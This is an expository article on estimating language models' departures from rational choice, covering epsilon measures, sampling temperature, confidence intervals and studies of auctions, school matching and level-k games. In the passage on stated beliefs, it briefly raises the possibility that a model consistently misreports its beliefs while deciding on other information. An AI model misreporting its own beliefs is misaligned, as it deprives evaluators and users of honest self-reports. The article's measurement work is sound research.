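# Measuring how far language models depart from rational choice: epsilon estimates, sampling temperature and confidence intervals

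## What it means to be rational up to epsilon

In economics and decision theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected value by its own standard of value. People fall short of this, and so do language models. When offered two gambles or placed in a bargaining game, a language model will sometimes pick an option that is worse than another available one. Many papers summarise the size of this shortfall as a single number, ε (epsilon), with a confidence interval. An agent with ε = 0 never falls short, and an agent with a small ε is rational "up to epsilon".

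ε can stand for several quantities. An ε of 0.15 may mean that the model picks the wrong option 15% of the time, or that it gives up 0.15 units of payoff. A model can give up that much payoff while picking the wrong option far more or far less than 15% of the time.

### Utility and the best option

Utility is a number that expresses how much an agent values an outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, an option *a* has an expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes *s*, weighted by their probabilities:

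U(a) = Σ p(s | a) · u(s)

Suppose someone can choose between $4 for certain and a coin flip that pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails. If utility is simply dollars, the flip is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the sure payment is worth 4, so the flip is better. If utility grows with the square root of dollars, as it might for someone who dislikes risk, the flip is worth 0.5 × 3.16 = 1.58 and the sure payment is worth 2, so the sure payment is better. Counting errors therefore requires a benchmark, which consists of the utilities, beliefs and decision rule that determine which option is best.

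The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the usual reason for using expected utility as the standard of rational choice, an argument that goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1944. Suppose an agent can compare any two gambles and its preferences never run in a circle. Suppose also that for any good, middling and bad gamble, some mixture of the good and bad ones is exactly as attractive as the middling one, and that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble never reverses the preference between them. Then there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The function has no natural unit, which matters later. For example, counting in cents instead of dollars multiplies every utility by 100 and changes no choice.

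In a game, the result also depends on the other players. A best response is a strategy with the highest expected utility given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies.

### Bounded rationality

The best-known objection to this picture concerns the computation it requires. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon pointed out that the rule requires a definite payoff for every possible outcome, a complete ranking of those payoffs, and a probability for each outcome. He saw no evidence that people do these computations in situations of any complexity. In chess, for example, a sequence of sixteen moves from the middle of a game allows about 10²⁴ legal variations. Simon examined fewer than 100 lines of play in each of two test positions by looking only for a clearly won position.

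An agent can have a positive ε without having done anything foolish. Simon's alternative chooser sets a threshold and accepts any option that meets it. Someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and regard $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory. Taking $16,000 looks like a $9,000 mistake if both offers are available at once, but it may be sensible if offers arrive one at a time and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next. Simon later called this kind of behaviour bounded rationality, meaning choice suited to the information and computing power that the chooser has. The encyclopedia quotes a related puzzle from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a person who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

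### How a language model chooses

To have a language model make a choice, a researcher writes a choice problem, meaning one set of options, into a prompt. The model computes a score for every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary. Software divides the scores by the sampling temperature T, turns the results into probabilities, and draws one token. At T = 0, it always takes the top-scoring token instead. The software adds the token to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. A parser, usually a short program, then searches the text for the answer and records it as one of the options.

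A model that reasons before answering may write thousands of tokens. The probability that it picks the coin flip is then the total probability of every possible text that ends in that choice. Nobody can add those up directly, so researchers give the model the same problem many times and count how often it picks each option. They use these counts to estimate P(a), the probability that the model picks option *a* for a given model version, prompt, temperature and parser. Changing any of these can change P(a).

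### Four measures of the shortfall

Let *b* be the best option under the benchmark. Suppose utility is dollars, *b* is the coin flip, and a model takes it with probability 0.8.

The error rate is the probability of choosing an option that is not the best one:

error rate = 1 − P(b)

Here it is 0.20. With square-root utility the same behaviour would have an error rate of 0.80.

The payoff loss, also called regret, is the expected utility of the best option minus that of the choice made, averaged over the model's choices:

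payoff loss = U(b) − Σ P(a) · U(a)

The model gives up $1 of expected value on a fifth of its choices, so it loses an average of $0.20 per choice. In general, the average loss per choice equals the error rate times the average loss per error.

Choice sensitivity, written λ (lambda), says how sharply choice probabilities follow differences in utility. It comes from the softmax model of choice, in which

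P(a) = exp(λ·U(a)) / Σ exp(λ·U(c))

with the sum running over all options *c*. At λ = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as λ goes to infinity it always maximises. For the coin flip, odds of 4 to 1 on a difference of $1 give λ = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 per dollar. A higher λ means a more rational agent, so it runs in the opposite direction from the other three measures.

The fourth measure needs no benchmark utilities. The researcher gives the agent a series of budgets to spend at different prices and asks whether any single utility function could account for all the purchases. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), the efficiency index for short, is the largest share of each budget at which the answer is yes. The shortfall is

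1 − CCEI, where CCEI is the largest *e* such that some increasing utility function ranks every bundle bought at least as high as any bundle costing up to *e* times as much

An index of 0.95 means that the contradictions disappear once each budget is treated as 5% smaller, and the shortfall from 1 is 0.05. The index measures only consistency. A model that spends every budget entirely on bread scores a perfect 1, even if its instructions were to buy equal amounts of bread and milk.

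The measures also differ in their units. Counting in cents changes the payoff loss from 0.20 to 20 and λ from 1.39 to 0.0139, but it doesn't affect the error rate or the efficiency index. Some researchers therefore rescale the loss. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) defines ε relative to the utility that a player could attain, so that 0 describes a best response and 1 allows any strategy. This definition deliberately doesn't specify how the player errs, whereas a softmax model assumes a particular pattern of errors.

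### Two agents, two rankings

The choice of measure can decide which of two agents looks more rational. Suppose agent A errs on 20% of its choices and each error costs $0.10, while agent B errs on only 2% but each error costs $10. B has the lower error rate, but A looks more rational by payoff loss because it loses $0.02 per choice on average, compared with $0.20 for B.

The earlier totals can arise even if A's problems are no easier than B's. Suppose both agents face the same two-option problems, half with options $0.10 apart and half with options $10 apart. If A gets 40% of the $0.10 problems wrong and none of the $10 problems, while B gets 4% of the $10 problems wrong and none of the $0.10 problems, each agent's totals are the same as before.

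| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate | 20% | 2% |
| Average cost of an error | $0.10 | $10 |
| Payoff loss per choice | $0.02 | $0.20 |
| Best-fitting λ, per dollar | 4.05 | 0.33 |

Choice sensitivity ranks the two agents in the same order as payoff loss, but its λ value is less reliable for B than for A. A softmax agent with λ = 4.05 behaves almost exactly like A. No softmax agent behaves like B, because the softmax model makes errors rarer as they lose more payoff. The best fit for B predicts errors on 49% of the low-stakes problems, and B makes none on them. The efficiency index cannot be calculated from these data because neither agent had a budget.

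The right ranking depends on its use. A company that lets an agent spend its money should care about the loss. Someone checking whether a model can follow the logic of a game may care more about the error rate, because the size of the stakes doesn't affect that question.

### Where the letter comes from

The usual reference for ε is a 1980 paper by the economist Roy Radner, *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*. Radner asked what happens in an industry when firms are content to get close to their optimal responses without quite reaching them. If the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms, a cartel of any given duration can then be an equilibrium. In this tradition ε is a ceiling on payoff loss. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, state the condition for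 an ε-Nash equilibrium, which every player's strategy must meet:

payoff from the player's own strategy ≥ payoff from any alternative − ε

Even when ε is defined as a loss of payoff, it means little unless we know when the loss is valued. A repeated prisoner's dilemma illustrates this. Two players earn 2 each per round if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect; a lone defector earns 3 and the other player gets −1. If the players know which round is last, exactly rational players defect in every round. If instead both cooperate until someone defects, and they are patient enough, the only profitable deviation is to defect in the last round, which gains 1. Discounted at 5% per round over 100 rounds, that gain is worth 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006 at the start, so with ε = 0.01 cooperation counts as an equilibrium if losses are measured from the start of the game. Measured in the last round, the loss from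 cooperating is 1, and for any ε below 1 the only equilibrium under this stricter definition is to defect in every round.

In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, ε can also be a probability. The ε-greedy rule takes a random action a fraction ε of the time and the action that looks best otherwise. ArtInt's textbook chapter *Exploration and Exploitation* notes that this rule treats all the inferior actions alike, whether they are nearly good or terrible. A random choice sometimes lands on the best action, so ε is not quite an error rate. With two options, the error rate is only half of ε.

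Experimental economists also model random errors in choice. Camerer and Harless (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, compared theories of risky choice by assuming that people make a mistake with the same probability on every question. Hey and Orme (1994) added random noise to the difference in value between the two options, which makes errors more likely when the options are close in value. Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, fitted both versions to 80 people who had each answered 100 questions twice. Each version fitted many subjects better than the other did, and which one fitted a given person better also depended on the theory of preference the researchers paired it with. There is no obvious reason to expect a single error model to fit all language models either.

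Recent work on language models uses both meanings. The thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines ε as an upper limit on the probability that a model deviates from its best response among strategies within its planning range, and reports 0.157 for GPT-4, a model from 2023. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) defines ε as the difference in value above which an agent reliably prefers the better of two coalitions, and reports about 0.15 for GPT-4. The first figure is a probability and the second is an amount of coalition value, so their similarity does not mean that one result replicates the other.

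Guo and colleagues also convert their ε into a choice sensitivity by setting λ = 1/ε, but this describes a different agent from the one in their definition. Their definition allows no errors when two options differ by more than ε. An agent that follows the softmax formula with λ = 1/ε picks the better option only 73% of the time when the gap is exactly ε, and this figure rises slowly as the gap grows.

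### What people want the number for

In *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues argue that evaluations meant to rank models rely too heavily on Nash equilibrium and overlook how deeply a model reasons. They use behavioural game theory to compare models in finer detail.

Others want to predict what agents will do in a market or an auction. *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction* (2019) replaces a single forecast with a range, from the worst to the best outcome possible if every participant is within ε of optimal play. The range can be wide even when ε is tiny. *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) discusses games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. An arbitrarily small misperception by the follower can reduce the leader's payoff by a fixed amount. You can't infer from an agent's own payoff loss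 how much its mistakes reduce everyone else's payoffs.

Formal guarantees make the most demanding use of ε. Guo and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, a stable division of agents into coalitions exists if ε is less than half the smallest difference in value between coalitions. In their experiments that threshold is about 0.04, but their estimates of ε run from 0.15 to 0.22, so the theorem does not apply to the models they tested, and they use a probabilistic bound instead. *The Deterministic Horizon* gives a bound on lost welfare that is proportional to ε times the highest value a task can have. This works when ε is a probability of error because payoff loss never exceeds the error rate times the largest possible loss. However, such a bound treats each of agent A's ten-cent mistakes as if it were the largest possible loss.

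### What a confidence interval claims

Every ε in this literature is an estimate from a finite number of choices. The estimand is the exact quantity being estimated, for a stated model, prompt set and temperature. If a model makes 80 errors in 400 independent choices, its estimated error rate is 0.20, and the standard large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.24.

The 95% means that if many researchers repeated the study and each computed an interval in the same way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true error rate. Any single interval either contains the true rate or does not, and the method assigns no probability to the specific range from 0.16 to 0.24. A repeat study of the same size will produce an estimate inside the first study's interval only about 83% of the time, because the second estimate has its own sampling error.

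A 95% Bayesian credible interval has the interpretation people usually want, which is that the true error rate lies inside it with probability 95%, given the prior and the statistical model. The prior is a probability distribution over possible error rates before seeing the data, which the researcher then updates on the results. With 400 choices and a prior that treats all error rates as equally likely, the interval again runs from about 0.16 to 0.24. The prior matters a good deal when there is little data. After 20 choices and no errors, the same flat prior gives an average estimate of about 0.05, while a prior worth ten earlier choices, five of them wrong, gives 0.17.

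Both kinds of interval depend on the benchmark being correct. If the researcher scored the coin flip as the best option but the prompt called for caution, the true error rate might be 0.80, and collecting more data would only narrow the interval around 0.20.

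## Fixing the best choice and counting departures from it

Before counting errors, the researcher has to decide which option is best in each problem and how to treat answers that name no option. Two careful studies can decide these differently and so report different error rates for the same model.

### The procedure

An estimate takes seven steps:

1. Fix the benchmark, and list the best options in every problem before looking at any answers.
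2. Write the choice problems. The error rate will describe only problems like these.
3. Balance the order of the options, so that the best one comes first as often as it comes second.
4. Put each problem to the model several times, each time in a fresh conversation with the same model version, prompt and temperature.
5. Parse each answer into one of the options.
6. Score each answer 1 if it falls outside the set of best options and 0 if it falls inside.
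7. Average the scores within each problem, then average over problems.

With J problems, where B_j is the set of best options in problem *j*, this gives

estimated error rate = (1/J) Σ (share of answers to problem *j* that fall outside B_j)

Balancing the order of the options matters because models can be biased toward the first one listed. Suppose a model picks the best option in 80% of its answers and the first-listed option in the other 20%. Its error rate is 0 if the best option always comes first, 0.20 if it always comes second, and 0.10 if the order is balanced.

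Averaging within each problem first keeps problems with many usable answers from outweighing the others. The error rate still depends heavily on the mix of problems. For example, adding an equal number of easy problems that the model never gets wrong halves the rate.

### Ties, refusals and unreadable answers

The formula uses a set of best options because two options can be equally good. If two options tie in 10% of the problems and the answer key lists only one of them, a model that never makes a mistake but picks between tied options at random will have a measured error rate of 0.05. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) had models play games in which two moves can earn the same payoff. They count any move that earns the maximum payoff as a best response to what the model expected.

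Missing answers can change the result more than ties do. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and picks the best option in 72, picks a worse one in 18, and refuses or gives an unparseable answer in 10. Dropping those ten gives an error rate of 18/90 = 0.20. Counting them as errors gives 0.28, and counting them as correct gives 0.18. Dropping them is harmless only if they would have been wrong about as often as the rest, and a model may well refuse or give unparseable answers more often on hard problems.

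How to score a missing answer depends on why it is missing. Zhang and Sarkar count a finished trial with no move as an error, so that a model can't raise its accuracy by declining to play, but they exclude trials in which the connection to the model failed. If declining is a sensible response, it should be one of the options. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, let models defer on a medical diagnosis and treat deferral as an action with its own penalty.

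Excluding trials can also affect one model's accuracy much more than accuracy across a whole study. In one of Zhang and Sarkar's games, the correct move against the most sophisticated opponent was also the move of a player who doesn't reason about opponents at all, so they dropped those trials. Keeping them would have raised accuracy from 31.9% to 32.9% across the whole study, and from 38.7% to 44.6% for Qwen 3.6 27B in that game.

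### Problems with a dominant strategy

Benchmarks differ in how much the researcher has to assume. The table runs from the fewest assumptions to the most.

| Kind of problem | What the researcher must assume | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One strategy is best whatever others do | More payoff is better than less | Bidding in a second-price auction |
| Lotteries with stated odds | A utility for each outcome | A sure $50 or a coin flip for $110 |
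| Choices that depend on the model's own beliefs | Utilities, and what the model believes | Accepting a job that carries a penalty for failure |
| Games with no dominant strategy | Utilities, and what the model should expect opponents to do | Trying to undercut an opponent's number |

A strategy is dominant if no alternative earns more, whatever the other players do. In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth $30 to a bidder. If the highest rival bid is $20, any bid above $20 wins the item for $20, and a lower bid forgoes that $10 profit. If the highest rival bid is $40, winning requires a bid above $40 and loses the bidder $10. Bidding $30 gives the better result in both cases. A bidder with any attitude to risk can therefore choose it without predicting the rivals' bids.

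Deferred acceptance is a procedure for assigning students to schools in which truthful ranking is a dominant strategy for students. Each student applies to the first school on their list. Each school provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicants and rejects the others, who then apply to the next school on their lists. A rejection doesn't hurt a student's chances at the next school, so students gain nothing by ranking a school lower because it is unlikely to admit them.

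Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested four models on both procedures at a temperature of 0.5. They chose models from 2024 and early 2025 because these still made enough mistakes to study. Each auction had three bidders with random values between $0 and $49, and each matching market had four students and four schools with one seat each. In the auctions, they compared the sealed bid with a rising price, where the bidder only has to decide whether to stay or leave. In the matching markets, they compared the full ranking with a series of questions about one school at a time.

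| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed bid | Average bid minus value, rising price | School pairs in the wrong order, full ranking | Wrong decisions, one school at a time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 | 6% | 8.2% (16 of 194) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 | 8% | 0% (0 of 179) |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 | 1% | 0% (0 of 188) |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 | 3% | 1.4% (3 of 210) |

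Only the last column is an error rate. In the average bid, overbids and underbids cancel out. Claude's sealed bids average only $0.50 below value, but they miss it by about $2 in one direction or the other. Converting bids into an error rate would also require deciding how far a bid can be from value before it counts as an error. In one auction, GPT-4o had a value of $34 and bid $33.90. That is an error if bids must match value exactly, but it reduces the bidder's profit only if the highest rival bid falls between those two amounts.

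The share of school pairs in the wrong order can also be mistaken for the share of rankings that contain an error. A ranking of four schools contains six pairs, so Claude's unrounded figure of 5.8% means about 0.35 wrong pairs per ranking. About 35% of its rankings are wrong if each faulty ranking has a single pair reversed, but only about 6% are wrong if each faulty ranking is completely backwards.

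The ranking measure doesn't work when questions are asked one at a time. A student who gets a place at the first school they accept never ranks a second one, and the software records this as zero pairs out of order. All four models had perfect scores on this measure. Zhu and colleagues therefore scored each individual answer against the schools still available, accepting ties and excluding final choices with only one school left. The last column shows the resulting error rates.

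Even a dominant strategy is a fair benchmark only if the model has understood the rules. Zhu and colleagues also tested four newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, whose bids were within 3 cents of their values on average. They then reworded the payment rule, describing a "price to win" set by the highest rival bid. The rewording had no effect on GPT-5, but Claude Sonnet 5, which had bid exactly its value before, now missed it by $8.70 on average. In many of its written plans, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly derived the best bid for a different auction, in which winners pay their own bids.

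When Zhu and colleagues told the four older models to be risk-averse, the average bid fell from $2.67 below value to $4.71 below. The lower bids are still errors, because truthful bidding is the best strategy in these auctions for anyone who prefers more money to less, whatever their attitude to risk.

### Stated odds and attitudes to risk

When a prompt states the odds of each lottery, the researcher must still choose the utilities, usually by setting utility equal to money. Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2024) did this in *STEER*, an early multiple-choice test of economic rationality. They described it as an easily understood reference point and did not claim that it was right in every circumstance.

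Their test covered 49 skills, from arithmetic to game theory, and they ran it on 14 models from 2023 at temperature 0. The best, GPT-4 Turbo, chose the right answer 63.6% of the time, an error rate of about 0.36. On the hardest questions it did no better than random guessing.

A random guesser has an error rate of 0.50 with two options and 0.75 with four, so Raman and colleagues also corrected accuracy for chance. They subtracted the guesser's accuracy from the model's and divided the result by the guesser's accuracy. This formula gives a perfect model a score of 1 on two-option questions but 3 on four-option questions, which makes averages over both kinds hard to interpret. Dividing by the guesser's error rate instead would give a perfect model a score of 1 on both.

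Some questions in *STEER* name the criterion for the best choice, and others don't. One describes a job that pays $82,500 and another that pays $75,000 with an even chance of a $20,000 bonus, and asks which maximises expected salary. A different question compares a drug that has a 35% chance of saving 1,500 patients and otherwise harms 500 with a drug that is equally likely to save 1,000 or harm 1,000, and asks only what the company should do. The first drug has the better average result, but someone who wanted the best chance of saving anyone would choose the second.

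The choice of benchmark can greatly change the measured error rate. Suppose a model can choose $50 for certain or a 50% chance of $110. The gamble has the higher expected value, $55, but the sure $50 has the higher expected utility if utility is the square root of the payoff, because √50 ≈ 7.07 and 0.5 × √110 ≈ 5.24. If the two benchmarks disagree in this way on 30% of a study's problems and agree on the rest, a model that always maximizes expected square-root utility has an error rate of 0.30 under expected value and 0 under square-root utility.

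Mild risk aversion is enough to produce this gap. If utility is dollars raised to a power, the sure $50 is better for any power below about 0.88, which includes the square root (a power of 0.5). The figure of 0.30 also depends on which problems the researcher chose. Doubling the share of problems on which the benchmarks disagree would double the model's error rate even if its behaviour stayed the same.

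One solution is to state the rule in the prompt, as the salary question does. The error rate then measures how well the model follows that rule, which is often what a user needs to know. Another solution is to estimate the model's utility function from its choices and count only the choices that depart from that function.

### Fitting the utility to the choices

If a researcher fits a utility function and counts errors on the same choices, the estimated error rate will be too low. Fitting selects the function that leaves the fewest errors in those choices, so it partly fits noise.

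Random choice is an extreme case that shows how large this effect can be. Suppose ten problems offer the same gamble against ten different sure amounts, and the researcher fits a single cut-off above which the sure amount is better. A model that picks either option with equal probability has a true error rate of 0.50 under any cut-off. But under the best-fitting cut-off, only 29% of the ten choices count as errors on average. With 100 problems, the average is still only about 42.5%.

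The general result is short. Let E(u) be the model's long-run error rate under utility function *u*, and let û be the function that fits a particular sample best. Then, averaging over samples,

error rate of û on the same sample ≤ lowest possible E(u) ≤ long-run error rate of û

The left inequality holds because the researcher chose û after seeing the noise in the sample, and the right one holds because no function can do better in the long run than the best one.

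The remedy is to score the fitted function on problems that were not used to fit it. The researcher might divide the problems into five groups, fit the utility on four, count errors on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been the test group once. For the coin-flipping model, this gives an error rate of 0.50 on average. For the model that follows square-root utility perfectly, it gives a rate close to 0 if there are enough problems to estimate the function accurately. In general the held-out rate is slightly too high, because a function fitted to limited data is not quite the best one, but the excess shrinks with more problems.

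All answers to the same problem must stay on the same side of the split. At a temperature of 0.5, about 40% of the sealed-bid plans that Zhu and colleagues collected exactly matched another plan by the same model for the same value. A random split of the answers would put duplicates on both sides, so the test data would partly repeat the data used for fitting.

Researchers need to restrict the utility function even when they hold out problems. If utility can depend on every detail of the prompt, any pattern of behaviour is optimal under some utility function. Yamin and colleagues rule this out by letting utility depend only on the action and the true state of the world.

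### What the model itself believes

Some decisions depend on probabilities that the prompt doesn't give. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models programming jobs that paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for a wrong one. For each job, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. The researchers used 512 sequences of nine jobs and chose the jobs so that the model could solve half of them.

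Suppose a model reports an 80% chance of success on every job and accepts them all, but half of the jobs fail. Its decisions are all correct by its own estimates, but half are wrong when scored by results. Barkan and colleagues found this kind of gap in models released up to late 2025. Every model was overconfident, and the researchers concluded that the decisions were approximately rational given the models' own estimates. Some models learned from failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came to accept only about half of the jobs and earned more, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting at nearly the same rate and made almost no profit.

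The evidence for rational decisions is weaker than it looks, because the researchers tested their confidence cut-offs on the same decisions they used to fit them. For each level of accumulated profit, from −$8 to $8, they chose the cut-off that best separated accepted jobs from declined ones, and these cut-offs correctly classified nearly all decisions. The bias from reusing the decisions should be small at profit levels with hundreds of them, but only two of the 512 sequences start with eight jobs that the model can't solve, so the cut-off at −$8 is fitted to at most about two decisions. A very low cut-off will also correctly classify most decisions by a model that accepts nearly every job, even if the model's reported confidence means nothing.

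Barkan and colleagues then derived a utility function from the cut-offs. At the cut-off *p*, a rational agent with profit *w* is indifferent between accepting and declining, which means that

u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − p) / p) · (u(w) − u(w − 1))

They report that utility rises with profit for every model, as rationality requires. But the equation guarantees this for any cut-offs strictly between 0 and 1, because each step in utility is a positive multiple of the one before. The result is therefore not evidence that the models are rational.

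The size of the steps does depend on the data. With a cut-off of 0.7, each extra dollar adds only 43% as much utility as the previous one, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. But the choices alone don't show whether a model that declines a job after reporting a 65% chance of success dislikes risk, is allowing for its own overconfidence, or is following the prompt's instruction to decline any job it wasn't confident about.

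Each model also gave its confidence and then its decision in a single line of text, so the decision could have followed from the number it had just written. Yamin and colleagues avoided this by asking for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks (heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children). The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

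The main test checks whether the stated probability contains all the information the model uses to decide. A model might give many patients the same 30% chance of heart disease. If the patients it diagnoses with the disease turn out to have it more often than the others, its decisions contain information that the 30% leaves out. Another test checks whether choices move in the right direction as the stated probability rises. It allows for any utilities, so a model fails only if no utilities could explain the pattern. If a model passes both tests, an agent with the stated beliefs and noisy but goal-directed choices could behave exactly as the model does.

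All 16 combinations of model and task failed the main test, but the size of the failure varied a great deal. Yamin and colleagues measured it by predicting each patient's true condition from the stated probability, with and without the model's decision, and scoring the predictions on held-out cases. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the others, but it didn't help in four of the 16 combinations. On the other test, nine combinations clearly moved in the right direction and only one, Llama on fever, clearly violated the condition.

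These results limit the use of stated beliefs as a benchmark. If a model reports a 30% chance of illness but diagnoses the illness because of information not reflected in that estimate, the scorer may count a well-informed decision as an error. Passing the tests would not prove that the reported beliefs are sincere either, since a model could misreport them consistently.

### Beliefs about opponents

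In a game without a dominant strategy, the best move depends on what the opponent will do. Zhang and Sarkar's study shows how a wrong belief about the opponent can look like a failure to choose well. It uses level-k reasoning, a standard model of limited strategic thinking. A level-0 player ignores the opponent, and a player at each higher level plays the best response to the level below.

In one game, two players each choose a whole number from 50 to 70 and receive that amount. A player whose number is exactly 2 below the opponent's gets a bonus of 24, and a player whose number is exactly 1 below gets a bonus of 8. A level-0 player chooses 70, a level-1 player undercuts that with 68, and each further level goes 2 lower. Against a level-5 opponent, who chooses 60, the correct move is 58.

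Many familiar games can't measure depth in this way because different levels produce the same move. Suppose two players divide a pile of items and get nothing if their claims overlap. A level-1 player claims whatever level 0 leaves, and a level-2 player claims whatever level 1 leaves, which is what level 0 claimed. Zhang and Sarkar therefore require each level within the tested range to have a different move. In one of their four games the correct moves are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, so a model that keeps subtracting 3 goes wrong at the fifth number.

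When the prompt described the opponent's level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the correct number in 49% of trials of the undercutting game (an error rate of 0.51), but 99% of its moves were within one level of the correct one. Another model extracted the expectations Sonnet wrote down while reasoning. These showed that, from about level 4 upwards, Sonnet tended to treat the opponent as one level less sophisticated than described and then respond correctly to that weaker opponent. Around the same point, the prompts also switched from describing the opponent in words to naming its level, so the wording may have caused part of the problem. The other three models were right in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game.

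In another version, the models had no description of the opponent but could look up 30 of its past moves, which the researchers generated with random noise. Even with the least noise, accuracy fell to between 10% and 18% in an all-pay auction, where everyone pays their bid. In a demand game it was below 3%. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that models struggle to infer an opponent's level from its behaviour.

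The study's benchmark may account for much of this drop. It counts only the best response to the opponent's most likely move as correct, but a different response can earn more on average against a noisy opponent. In the demand game, two players claim shares of 20. If the claims add up to more than 20, the lower claimant receives 80% of their claim and the other gets nothing. A level-1 opponent's most likely claim is 19, but under the study's formula it makes that claim only 41% of the time and usually claims less. The benchmark counts 18 as the correct response, which earns 5.9 on average, while a claim of 15 earns 10.5.

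The same calculation is consistent with the results in the other games. Against a level-1 opponent in the all-pay auction, the "correct" bid of 2 earns 7.4 on average and a bid of 3 earns 8.1. Between 77.5% and 89.5% of the models' bids in that game were within one level of the "correct" one. In the undercutting game, a level-1 opponent makes its most likely move about 96% of the time, so noise has little effect, and accuracy stayed above 80%. A model that studied the past moves and maximised its expected payoff would therefore do well in the undercutting game but have an error rate close to 1 in the demand game.

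## Measuring the payoff a model gives up

For a single decision, payoff loss compares the model's choice with the best option. In a game, it compares the model's strategy with the best deviation, meaning a best response to what the other players do:

payoff loss = (highest payoff from any strategy against the same opponents) − (payoff from the model's own strategy)

Suppose a model plays rock-paper-scissors for $1 a round, choosing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against an opponent who always plays scissors, it wins $0.25 a round on average. Always playing rock would win $1, so the payoff loss is $0.75. Against an opponent who mixes the three moves equally, every strategy averages zero, so the loss is zero.

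Researchers often want a measure that doesn't depend on a particular opponent. One such measure is exploitability, the amount a strategy loses to the opponent best suited to beat it. Here that opponent always plays paper and wins $0.25 a round.

When several players have losses, the researcher has to combine them into one number. Suppose one player could gain 0.3 by deviating and the other could gain 0.1. *Bootstrap Statistics for Empirical Games* (Wiedenbeck, Cassell and Wellman, 2014) uses the largest gain, 0.3. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the average, 0.2. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds the gains to get 0.4, then rescales the sum. Only the largest gain matches the definition of an ε-equilibrium, in which no player can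 gain more than ε by deviating.

### Comparing losses across tasks

A loss of 5 is half of what is at stake if payoffs run from 0 to 10, but only 0.5% if they run from 0 to 1,000. An average of raw losses over two such tasks mostly reflects the one with the larger range. The usual solution is to divide each loss by the payoff range, the highest possible payoff minus the lowest. Nie and colleagues divide by twice the range because they add two players' gains. If payoffs run from −1 to 1, gains of 0.3 and 0.1 give a normalised loss of 0.4/4 = 0.10.

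The range can depend on outcomes that don't affect the decision. If a model takes $5 when $10 was available, its normalised loss is 1. Adding a third option that costs the player $990 reduces this to 0.005, even if the model would never choose it. The raw loss and the range are therefore worth reporting as well.

Another way to interpret a loss is to compare it with that of a player who moves at random. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, did this for three open-weight models from 2024 with 12 to 14 billion parameters. The models played five small games with hidden information, including two simple forms of poker, against four opponents. The researchers valued each move using a strategy very close to a Nash equilibrium. Across 180 combinations of model, memory setting, game and opponent, the models clearly lost less than the random player in 100 and clearly lost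 more in 39. In 17 the interval was too wide to tell, and in the other 24 the model repeated one policy.

The models ran at temperature 0, so repeated runs differed only in the cards dealt. These intervals therefore reflect variation from the deal and don't include random variation in the models' answers.

Kingston and colleagues also warn against treating distance from an equilibrium strategy as a measure of lost payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock is far from the equilibrium mix, but it loses nothing against an opponent who plays that mix.

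### When payoffs are exact

If the researcher knows every payoff and the model outputs its strategy as probabilities, the researcher can calculate the loss directly. Nie and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B tables of random payoffs for two-player zero-sum games. The model had to output a mixed strategy for each player, and a game counted as solved if the normalised loss was below 0.10. It solved 34% of games with two moves per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Giving every move equal probability would have solved 18%, 4% and 4%.

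These percentages count only the best of four answers, so they overstate how well the model typically does. Fine-tuning on small solved games raised the score on five-move games to 61% by this measure, but to only 33% using just the first answer. A user normally can't pick out the best answer, because that requires calculating each answer's loss.

The best deviation is harder to find in larger games, but it can still be computed exactly. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find it without sampling.

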